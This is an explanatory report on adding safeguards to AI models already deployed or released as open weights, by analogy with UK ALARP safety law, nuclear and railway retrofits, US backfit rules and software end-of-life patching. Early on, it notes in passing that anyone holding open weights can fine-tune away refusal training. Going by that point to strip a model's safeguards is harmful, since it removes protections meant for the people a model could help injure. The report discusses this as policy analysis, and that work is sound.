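# Adding new safeguards to AI models already in use or released as open weights

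## What does it mean to retrofit a safeguard to an AI model?

Retrofitting a safeguard means adding a protective measure to something already in use. Operators of mines, factories and power stations have done this for generations. AI developers now face the same task because better protections for a model often appear after its public release.

Suppose a developer builds a filter that catches more requests for help with making weapons, and wants to add it to two models that it released the year before. The first runs on the developer's computers, and people use it over the internet. The developer can put the filter in front of this model within days, and every request will then pass through it. The second model is a file that the developer published for anyone to download. Some people who have copies may choose to install the filter, but the developer cannot make them, and the old file runs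 just as well without it.

AI law has only begun to address whether a developer must add a new safeguard to a model already in use, and what anyone can ask of the developer once the model's weights are public. British safety law has dealt with a similar question for decades. It requires those who run hazardous workplaces to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the duty lasts for as long as the workplace operates.

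### Weights, training and filters

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text the model produces in response to an input. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

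After this process, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. Developers therefore train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. This refusal training changes the model's weights, so copying the weights also copies the safeguard. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the safeguard by fine-tuning the model to refuse less.

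A classifier, such as the filter in the example above, is a separate model that screens the user's request or the main model's answer and can block either. Because it is not part of the main model's weights, a developer can replace it without changing the main model, but it does nothing unless whoever runs the model switches it on.

That is why it matters who runs the model. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users only send it requests and receive answers. An open-weight model has weights that others can download, run and alter. People often publish their altered versions, called derivative models, which may lack some of the original's protections. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), singled out Chinese developers' open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control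 after release.

### Upgrade, restrict, withdraw or recall

Once a better safeguard exists, a developer might do any of four things about the older model. People often confuse these options, partly because the same word can mean different things for the two kinds of model.

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Upgrade:** keep the model in service with a better safeguard | The developer changes the classifier or fine-tunes the weights | The developer publishes a safer version, and holders of the old one decide whether to switch |
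| **Restrict:** keep the model but narrow its use | The developer limits who has access, or turns off risky features | The developer can put conditions on new downloads, but has no technical hold over existing copies |
| **Withdraw:** stop further supply | Access ends, and all use ends with it | The developer's own downloads end, while existing copies still work and other sites may still offer them |
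| **Recall:** also retrieve or disable copies already supplied | Users never held a copy, so there is nothing to retrieve | The developer can ask people to delete their copies, and usually cannot check whether they did |

Withdrawal causes the most trouble because its effect depends on how the model was released. Switching off a hosted model completely removes the risk from that model, but taking down open weights leaves all the copies people have already downloaded. People who demand that a dangerous open-weight model be "withdrawn" are therefore asking for much less than it appears. With a hosted model, they may be asking for too much, since withdrawal takes the model away from everyone, including the many users who would hardly have noticed an upgrade.

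### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading case on what is "reasonably practicable" concerns a colliery timberman who died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell because of a hidden defect. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it proved that securing them had not been reasonably practicable. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the advice organisation CASCAIDr, artificial supports already held up more than half of the existing roads, but the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this one. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that the Board had not proved its defence.

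Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still bases its guidance to inspectors on these two passages.

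The test is deliberately weighted towards safety. Under ALARP, a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

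HSE offers no formula for cases between those extremes, but the basic calculation is simple. If C is the sacrifice and B is the money value of the harm the measure would avert, the duty-holder may leave the measure out only when C/B exceeds some disproportion factor. That factor is always well above one, and in HSE's view it rises with the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), repeats the factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. At a factor of ten, a safeguard that averts £1 million of expected harm is compulsory unless it costs more than £10 million. ONR treats such sums as an aid to a mainly qualitative judgement and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis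 alone as proof.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the foundation of the modern system, uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same test. Section 40 requires an accused duty-holder to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This is hard for an operator that never considered a measure, as in *Edwards*.

A firm also cannot use a lack of money as an excuse, because HSE ignores a firm's size and finances in order to hold all duty-holders to the same standard. It counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, plus the cost of lost productivity and any temporary shutdown, and subtracts whatever the firm gains from the measure. If the same rule applied to AI, a start-up could not defend a weaker safeguard by saying it could not afford a stronger one.

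### A duty that continues

The roadway in *Edwards* was already in use, and the dispute was over what the Board should have added to it. The duty likewise continues after a plant opens. ONR calls it ongoing and expects operators to review their risk assessments periodically and reduce risks further where they reasonably can.

Operators and inspectors seldom do the full calculation. Instead, they compare the plant with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator accepts as normally sufficient for the hazard. Good practice changes over time. As HSE points out, new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A plant can therefore fall short of the law even if nothing in it has changed.

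HSE lists the idea that standards must rise continually among the "fallacies" about ALARP. Duty-holders should review new controls from time to time, but they need to adopt one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and the law often requires less of old plant than of new. HSE also tells its staff not to enforce a stricter control merely because a few firms have adopted it. The control remains voluntary until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. By the same reasoning, one AI company's excellent classifier would not by itself set the standard for other companies. HSE does press for stronger controls if evidence shows that a hazard is greater than people thought, and it accepts lighter ones if the hazard is smaller.

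The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) gives some idea of how quickly a duty-holder must act on new knowledge. In the years before 1990, knitting workers were exposed to average daily factory noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90. By three votes to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on that code until 1988, when a draft European directive with a lower limit became generally known, and then had two more years to put protection in place. Two companies that had understood the danger by the beginning of 1983 were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, five years before the rest.

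The two dissenting judges would have been much stricter. In their view, employers should have known from the material available by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing, and ear protection would not have cost an inordinate amount. The case was decided under negligence and the older Factories Act 1961, so it is only a guide to the 1974 Act. The majority's approach still suits AI fairly well, since developers who test their own models often learn of a weakness before anyone else does. The two years' grace is harder to apply to AI, because it allowed time for fitting out factories, and a developer that can switch on a filter within days would struggle to justify a similar delay.

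### Whether the duty reaches AI models

ALARP binds employers and operators under UK safety law. As of early December 2026, no UK statute appears to apply it to AI models as such. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It identified gaps including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. It suggested several remedies, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

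Ministers do not seem keen to legislate. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it did (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, disagrees and thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

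Existing safety law covers some AI, however. Section 6 of the 1974 Act places duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. In a written answer on 5 June 2018, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Buscombe told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that this section applies to AI and machine learning software. That reading of the Act is not obvious. Pinsent Masons' guide to product regulations protecting workers explains that an "article for use at work" means plant or a component of plant, and that plant means machinery, equipment or an appliance. Software that steers a factory robot easily fits that definition, but a general-purpose chatbot that somebody misuses at home does not.

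Even where section 6 applies, it requires little that resembles a retrofit. If a serious risk comes to light after supply, the supplier must take steps to send customers revised safety information, so far as is reasonably practicable, but the section does not expressly require the supplier to modify the article. It also limits a supplier's duties to "matters within his control", which would matter a great deal to a developer whose weights are on thousands of other people's computers.

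Section 3 is broader and requires every employer to run its operations in a way that does not expose people it does not employ to health or safety risks, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The literal wording might cover a British company whose hosted model helps one person injure another. HSE describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and the products people use in them. It plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

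For AI models in general, ALARP is an analogy, and it holds better for responsibility than for control. Safety law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for it, and it is fair to ask a developer that knows of a better safeguard why it has not used it. But a mine owner controls a roadway for as long as people walk along it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model starts to lose control of the model when someone first downloads it.

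Weighing the sacrifice is also awkward, because ONR counts only what falls within the duty-holder's own undertaking. If a filter wrongly blocks a chemist's legitimate question, the chemist's lost time would not count, except perhaps as lost business for the developer. For some AI safeguards, losses of that kind could well be the largest. There is also much less settled good practice for AI models than for boilers or mines. For new technologies, HSE advises duty-holders to follow whatever good practice exists and then ask what more they could do to reduce the risk. The presumption is that they will take those further measures unless a direct comparison shows the sacrifice to be grossly disproportionate.

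## How does UK safety law treat existing plant?

British regulators have worked out in some detail what operators of reactors, chemical works and railways must add to equipment designed to older standards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compares an old plant with what it would accept today and expects the operator to correct any shortfall so far as is reasonably practicable. Part of the shortfall may lawfully remain for the rest of the plant's life, and much of the guidance is about how large that part can be.

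### The same good practice for new and old plant

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for the regulator's inspectors, sets out the basic rule. Designers of a new plant should follow current good practice as a starting point, then consider whether any further measures are reasonably practicable. The operator of an existing plant should compare it with the same good practice and adopt whatever is missing, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects this comparison during safety reviews and upgrades, and whenever a code or standard becomes stricter.

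An operator that cannot reasonably adopt the full measure should still look for partial solutions or alternatives. For instance, if a chemical works has no room for a modern blast wall, the operator might move the control room further away or keep less explosive material on site.

Cost-benefit analysis also has a different baseline for existing plant than for new plant. HSE measures every option for an existing plant against the present situation. A plant that has not been built has no present situation to measure against, and the cost of its safety features is hard to separate from the cost of building it. Designers therefore start from an option they know is reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and ask what more they could do. They cannot reargue whether each item of good practice is worth its cost.

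HSE also holds new designs to a higher standard. Under its *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, a new facility is expected to carry no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. The design stage offers the most scope for reducing risk because engineers can still remove a hazard instead of adding protection against it. HSE holds existing plant only to good practice, which may be some way below the best. However, inspectors can ask an operator whether a higher standard that others already achieve has in effect become good practice.

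If the risk is already very low and an upgrade would reduce it only slightly, HSE may decide not to pursue a shortfall and to use its time on other work. The operator still has the legal duty, so it cannot treat a lack of enforcement as proof that it has complied.

### Why old plant may keep a higher risk

HSE names four factors that can leave an old plant with more risk than a similar new one, even after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable:

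- whether it is feasible to fit the measure to the existing plant;
- the extra cost of retrofitting the measure, compared with designing it into a new plant;
- the risk of the installation work, which the operator must weigh against the later benefit; and
- how much longer the plant will run.

Retrofitting often costs more because engineers have to work around existing walls and pipes, and the plant may have to stop while they do it. HSE expects the operator to minimise the cost of any shutdown, for example by doing the work during planned maintenance. A measure that would not justify a special shutdown may therefore become reasonably practicable at the next scheduled one. ONR likewise lets the operator count only the cost of the extra time if the work prolongs an outage that would have happened anyway.

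Installing a safeguard can also be dangerous. Workers may have to cut into pipes that have held toxic gas, or climb above running machinery. If the installation would put people at more risk than the safeguard would ever remove, the operator has a good reason to leave it out, however cheap it is.

HSE does not list age as a factor, but ONR asks operators to consider a facility's age and future use. Age matters mainly because it affects the other factors. The case for leaving a forty-year-old plant as it is is weak if the plant is easy to modify and has decades left to run.

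Fitting a device everywhere on a large system may cost far too much, but fitting it may still be practicable at a few locations where the risk is unusually high or the installation cost is low. HSE expects operators to check those locations separately before ruling the device out.

### One safeguard on three plants

An invented example shows how much the remaining life of a plant can matter. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a safeguard would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000. On average, the safeguard would prevent

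10 × (1/1,000 − 1/5,000) = 0.008 deaths a year.

At £2 million for each death prevented, this is worth £16,000 a year. The safeguard costs £600,000 if engineers design it into a new plant and £1.5 million if they retrofit it to an old one. For simplicity, the table leaves out discounting, running costs and lost production.

| Plant | Cost | Total benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
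| New, with 40 years to run | £600,000 | £640,000 | 0.94 |
| Old, with 40 years left | £1.5 million | £640,000 | 2.3 |
| Old, with 5 years left | £1.5 million | £80,000 | 19 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, only the plant with five years left can operate without the safeguard. The old plant with 40 years left must install it, even though the safeguard costs more than twice the value of its benefit.

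The two old plants differ only in their closing dates. The operator must retrofit the safeguard if the plant has at least about 31 years left to run at a factor of 3, or about nine years at a factor of 10. An operator that wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to argue for a low factor and an early closing date.

The plant with five years left might still need a simpler safeguard. Suppose one costs £100,000 and cuts the chance of the accident to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £10,000 a year, or £50,000 before the plant closes. The cost is only twice the benefit, so the operator must fit the simpler safeguard even though it can justify omitting the full one.

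People often quote HSE's circular SPC/Permissioning/39, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, for the disproportion factor, but HSE has marked it as withdrawn. It set a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that were almost low enough to be broadly acceptable, rising to at least 10 for risks that were almost unacceptable. Those numbers are close to John Locke's for risks to the public and may well be sensible, but nobody should cite the circular as HSE's current position. The circular also warned that a measure required of new plant may not be reasonably practicable on old plant. That warning is safer to rely on because HSE's current guidance makes the same point.

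A factor of 3 is probably too low for this example anyway. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, repeats the long-standing British limits on tolerable risk, which are a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. If the ten people in the example were neighbours who were always within range, each would face ten times the public limit. The safeguard would only reduce that to twice the limit, so a regulator would question whether the plant should be running at all.

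### Plants that are about to close

An ageing facility may have smaller safety margins than a modern one, and its operator may argue that an upgrade is not worth making so late in the facility's life. Under its October 2025 guidance on ALARP, ONR may accept this argument if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. The remaining life should also be short compared with the life the designers intended, and the operator must keep monitoring the plant and update its case using current data and standards.

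The risk must stay below ONR's basic safety level, the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop work unless there is no safer alternative. That exception matters for radioactive waste stores, for example, where the waste is still dangerous after work stops.

ONR points out that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk, so passing the ALARP test does not guarantee that a plant will be allowed to keep running.

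Without the fixed date that ONR insists on, an owner could keep extending a plant's life and never have to fit the safeguard. Suppose the owner of the old plant in the example extends its life by five years at a time. The ratio is 19 at each decision, so the owner never fits the safeguard. After eight such periods the plant has run for 40 years, and the true ratio over that time was 2.3. The owner should have fitted the safeguard at the start, even though each decision looked reasonable at the time.

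An earlier guide, ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), guarded against this. An operator could cite its closing date as a reason not to make an improvement if the improvement would help only during normal operation and would not be ready before the plant shut down. The operator also had to guarantee the date, for instance in a letter to the regulator. Without a guarantee, it had to assume at least ten more years of normal operation. In the example, that assumption would cut the ratio from 19 to 9.4, which would make the safeguard compulsory if the factor were 10.

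ONR replaced that guide in June 2026 but said that it had not fundamentally changed the standards it expects. In its 2026 draft principles, ONR adds that an operator should never justify a higher risk solely by its short duration. Inspectors should also be cautious if an operator keeps extending the period because it has failed to finish the work needed to bring the risk back down.

The draft is slightly more lenient than the 2025 guidance towards old installations whose risk exceeds the basic safety level. They may keep operating if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down or restricting what it does.

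### Periodic safety reviews

An operator could easily go for years without checking whether its plant had fallen behind, so the nuclear industry uses periodic safety reviews. Every holder of a nuclear site licence must have arrangements for reviewing its safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe. The licence does not set an interval, but in its June 2026 guide, *Safety cases*, the regulator, ONR, expects a review at least every ten years unless the operator can robustly justify a longer gap. ONR can also order a review.

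During the review, the operator compares the plant with current national and international standards and checks that the safety case still describes the plant accurately. It looks for wear, obsolete equipment and parts it can no longer replace. It also considers new research, as well as accidents and operating experience at similar plants worldwide. It then judges whether the plant is fit to run for another ten years or so and draws up a programme of improvements.

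In its 2022 guide, ONR said that ten years is long enough for standards, technology and scientific knowledge to change, and for the effects of ageing and many small modifications to build up. It also expected shorter interim reviews, normally every one to three years. Operators may spread the ten-yearly review over the decade by reviewing one topic at a time. They still have to bring the results together every ten years, because separate reviews could miss problems that affect the whole plant.

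The process is slow, taking about five years in ONR's illustrative timetable for a high-hazard site. The operator finishes planning the review about two years before submitting it, and a year later has identified the main improvements and begun work on them. ONR gives its decision about a year after submission. By then the operator should usually have made the necessary safety improvements, and any remaining work should be complete two years after the decision.

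If a review uncovers a major shortfall that compromises safety, ONR expects the operator to act immediately, even if the review is unfinished. The operator should also make obviously beneficial improvements before it has worked out the full programme. For less urgent problems, it may use temporary measures until a permanent solution is ready.

A review can become mere paperwork. ONR's guide reproduces criticisms from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 service personnel. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for old aircraft that did little more than gather design documents from decades before. Some described the aircraft as it was originally designed and ignored its deterioration and maintenance problems. Others set out to argue that an aircraft was safe without properly examining what might make it unsafe.

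### Train protection on British railways

In the 1990s, Britain had to decide how much protection to add to a rail network that was already running. In March 1989, trains had passed red signals at Purley and Bellgrove, and fatal accidents followed. The inquiry into an earlier accident at Clapham took these into account and recommended that British Rail test and then install Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which continuously supervises the driver. Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective* explains that trials on two routes showed this was possible but difficult and expensive. In 1994 the government accepted British Rail's conclusion that the cost of fitting ATP across the network would be disproportionate to the benefit.

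The railway still had to look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk, such as better driver training and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). TPWS is a simpler device that applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

TPWS sends electromagnetic tones from pairs of loops on the track. At the signal, two loops lie next to each other. When the signal is red, the first loop arms the equipment on the train and the second triggers the brakes. Further back, another pair is spaced some distance apart, and the first loop starts a timer. If a train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. Research at the time suggested that braking about 300 metres before the signal could avoid roughly 70% of the harm from these accidents.

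The engineers designed TPWS to be fitted to existing trains. Every train already had an older warning device with a connection to the brakes, so they made the new box fit the same space and mountings. Fitters could convert a train in one night shift without taking it out of service.

Equipping every signal would still have cost too much, so the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required protection mainly where a mistake could do the most harm. These places were signals guarding junctions on passenger lines, buffer stops on those lines, and locations where trains had to slow by 30% or more from at least 60 miles per hour. HSE also wanted to cover temporary speed restrictions, but accepted that installing and removing the equipment would probably create more risk than it prevented.

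HSE later agreed to another substitution, described in *Train Protection and Warning System*, its notice about an exemption from part of the regulations. HSE had asked for an alternative with a greater safety benefit than the work it was excusing. It required Network Rail, which runs the track, to fit an advanced version of TPWS to other signals instead. Network Rail estimated that this would mean nearly 500 installations.

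The deadline for fitting the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was the end of 2003, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000). By then, the railway had fitted it to all trains and more than 12,000 signals, according to APM's *The Train Protection and Warning System*. Network Rail's *Great Western first to complete railway safety programme* (2003) put the cost at £500 million and called the programme the biggest single investment in safety on Britain's railways to date, while RailwayPeople's *Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* gives £585 million.

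Network Rail (2003) reported that the most serious cases of trains passing red signals had already fallen by 80% where TPWS was in place. A later study for the company, Sotera Risk Solutions' *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy*, found that TPWS and other measures together had cut the risk from such incidents by 90% across the network. Before the programme, these incidents had caused a fatality about every 15 months on average. Rail Engineer found no accident in the two decades or so after 1999 that involved death or serious injury and was fundamentally caused by a driver's mistaken response to a signal.

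TPWS was only partly responsible for the improvement, because driver training and signalling design also got better over the same period. The decision to reject ATP looks better in hindsight than it must have looked in 1999. Fatal accidents happened at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, while the railway was still developing or preparing to install TPWS, the cheaper system. Both were on a route with ATP, but one train had its equipment switched off and the other had none.

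After those accidents, a public inquiry reconsidered whether TPWS was good enough. It recommended continuing the programme and fitting a more advanced European system to the main lines by 2008. About 20 years after the TPWS programme finished, the European system was still far from complete. If the railway had waited for it, passengers would have gone much longer without either system. ATP has itself become old plant, and Sotera describes the version on the Chiltern route as obsolete.

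### American and European rules

American nuclear law puts much more of the burden on the regulator than UK law does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change to an approved plant a "backfit" if it results from a new rule or a new interpretation of an existing one. Under 10 CFR 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*), the NRC must normally produce a documented analysis before it imposes a backfit. It must find that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Relevant factors include the cost of downtime, any extra complexity, and whether the plant's age makes the change less useful or practical.

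The NRC does not need this analysis to make a plant comply with its licence or existing rules, or to ensure what the law calls adequate protection of the public. It must require any backfit that is necessary for adequate protection. Cost may influence how the operator achieves that protection, but cannot excuse a failure to achieve it. According to the NRC (1998), the present rule dates from 1988, when the agency revised an earlier version after a federal appeals court ruled on the use of costs in safety decisions.

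The NRC has used both routes for similar equipment. In 2012 it ordered some reactors to have reliable vents for releasing pressure from the containment, and justified the order as necessary for adequate protection. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work in a severe accident, but justified that order as a substantial safety improvement worth the cost.

In the plant example, the retrofit with 40 years left would cost 2.3 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, a British operator would have to install it. The NRC would probably struggle to justify requiring the same upgrade, given its cost, unless it could show that adequate protection depended on it. The two systems differ most when the risk is hard to estimate, because uncertainty makes it harder for a British operator to prove that it need not act and for the US regulator to prove that an operator must.

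The American approach does benefit operators by protecting them from a regulator that keeps changing its mind, and the NRC may soon extend that protection. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission proposed in July 2026 to raise the threshold for changes that it can require during construction. It also proposed allowing licence renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. Longer renewals could strengthen the case for some retrofits, since the plants would have more years to benefit from them. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

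European law is closer to the British position. Article 8a of the Euratom nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, sets an objective of preventing accidents and avoiding radioactive releases that happen too early for emergency measures to work or are so large that protective measures could not be limited in area or time. The objective applies in full to installations first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014. For older installations, it is a reference for making reasonably practicable improvements in good time.

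Article 8c, as quoted in the ONR guide of 2022, requires licence holders to reassess safety at least every ten years and identify further improvements, using the Article 8a objective as the reference. An old reactor may therefore fall short of the directive's standard for new ones, but its operator must keep measuring the shortfall and reducing it where reasonably practicable. The UK has left Euratom, but ONR's 2026 draft principles still include avoiding large or early releases among the aims for nuclear installations.

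## Who fixes software after support has ended?

The owner of an old reactor can argue against an upgrade on the grounds that the plant will soon close. Software companies also set end dates for their products, but only the company's own work stops then. People often keep running the product for years on computers the company does not control. In that respect, an open-weight AI model is more like old software than like a reactor.

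### What happens when support ends

Researchers and criminals keep finding flaws in software long after its release. During a product's support period, the vendor (the company or project that produces it) repairs them with patches, which are updates that replace the faulty code. Support ends on an end-of-life date, which vendors often announce years ahead. For example, Greenough (2026) explains in *WordPress PHP Versions 2026* that each version of PHP, a programming language for building websites, gets two years of general bug fixes and then two years of security fixes only. After that, the PHP project stops fixing that version.

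When support ends, users can move to a newer version, pay for extended support if the vendor sells it, get fixes from somebody else, or disconnect the machine from other computers. Many do none of these things. Their software works as well as before, but any flaw discovered after that remains unfixed.

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, about ten years after releasing it. Many older PCs did not meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11, so Microsoft offered Extended Security Updates, which provided security fixes but no new features. Under the terms in force when support ended, home users could receive these updates until 13 October 2026 for a one-time payment of $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. In the European Economic Area, the updates were free without the backup.

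Organisations could buy up to three years of updates, at $61 per device for the first year and double the previous price each year after that. Protecting one PC for all three years would cost $427. The updates give an organisation time to replace its machines, while the rising price discourages it from taking longer than it needs.

### WannaCry

In 2017 attackers exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019) gives the dates. On 14 March, Microsoft released patches for flaws in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting them. On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's computers and demanded a ransom.

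Owners of supported versions had already had nearly 60 days to install the patch. Windows XP users were worse off because Microsoft had ended support for most XP computers in 2014, according to Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017). XP was by then in "custom support only", a paid arrangement for customers who could not yet stop using it.

On the day of the WannaCrypt attack, Microsoft let everybody download a patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. Its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called this "highly unusual" and justified it by the potential impact on customers and their businesses. The company also said it had acted on the principle of protecting its "customer ecosystem overall".

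Since XP was still in custom support, Microsoft probably had little left to develop. If ALARP had applied, Microsoft would have struggled to show that the cost of giving everyone the patch was grossly disproportionate to the harm it could prevent, and struggled even more to explain why XP users had to wait until May. One plausible reason for the delay is that free patches would have made it easier for customers to stay on XP.

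The patch came too late for computers that WannaCry had already locked. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 of these trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices. NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop WannaCry locking devices on the evening of the attack.

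Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although many people blamed the NHS's continued use of Windows XP. Microsoft had released a free patch for Windows 7 in March, two months earlier, but nobody had installed it on these devices. This does not mean that XP was safe. Windows 7 would probably have accounted for most of the infections even if both systems were equally vulnerable, because more than 90% of NHS devices used it and only about 5% of the NHS's IT estate used XP.

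NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts and failed every one, but it had no power to make them improve. After the attack began, NHS England required trusts to confirm that they had installed the patch.

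Some hospitals could not have patched everything themselves, because MRI scanners and other medical equipment had XP built in and usually only the supplier could update it. The National Audit Office said trusts could still have disconnected these machines from the network, even if staff then had to do some tasks by hand. Properly managed firewalls, which control traffic between a network and the internet, would have protected even unpatched computers. HSE expects the operator of an old plant to look for partial safeguards like these when it cannot install the full one.

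### BlueKeep

Microsoft made another exception soon after WannaCry, releasing further patches for XP and other unsupported versions and citing an "elevated risk" of attacks by governments (Windows Central, *Microsoft issues security patches for Windows XP to combat elevated cyberattack risk*).

Microsoft again patched unsupported versions of Windows on 14 May 2019, this time to fix BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows service that lets people control a computer remotely. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by the user, so a malicious program could have spread from machine to machine as WannaCry had. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) said that the company had seen no attacks but thought it highly likely that somebody would write one. Unlike with WannaCry, Microsoft released the patches for XP and Windows Server 2003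 before any known attack and on the same day as those for supported versions.

Two weeks later, nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable, according to reports Microsoft cited in its reminder. As with WannaCry, Microsoft could write and publish the patch, but its effect depended on thousands of other people installing it.

Installing the patch did not make XP as safe as a modern system. Microsoft still advised XP users to upgrade, and pointed out that BlueKeep did not affect Windows 8 or Windows 10. It attributed this to design improvements in those versions, many of which it could not "backport", or adapt for an older version. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with old industrial plants, where they can add a device but cannot redo the design.

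### PHP in October 2026

PHP runs about 71% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu*. On 21 October 2026 the project released four updates to fix two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35.

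Jadin (2026) notes in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that the release left PHP 8.1 and earlier without a patch from the project itself. Jadin works for Reclaim Hosting, which runs websites for universities and schools. The company used a backported patch on some systems running PHP 7.4 to 8.1.

Outsiders can often fix unsupported versions of PHP because its source code is public, whereas Windows XP customers largely depended on Microsoft. Greenough says that Linux suppliers, paid support services and web hosts continue to patch old PHP, often without the website owner knowing. Similarly, anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a safeguard that its developer did not provide.

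Many websites depend on this unofficial help. Greenough found in late November that 31% of sites using WordPress, a popular program for managing websites, ran a version of PHP that the PHP project no longer fixed. Another 22% used PHP 8.2, which loses support on 31 December 2026, so the total would then rise to 53% if nobody upgraded.

*2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) reports a scan that found about 2.65 million servers still displaying the version number of PHP 7.4, which lost support in 2022. That was more than three times the number running PHP 8.2. Some of the PHP 7.4 servers may have been safe, because a backported patch does not necessarily change the displayed version number.

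The PHP project also left unsupported versions out of its next round of fixes, according to Greenough. In November, it patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

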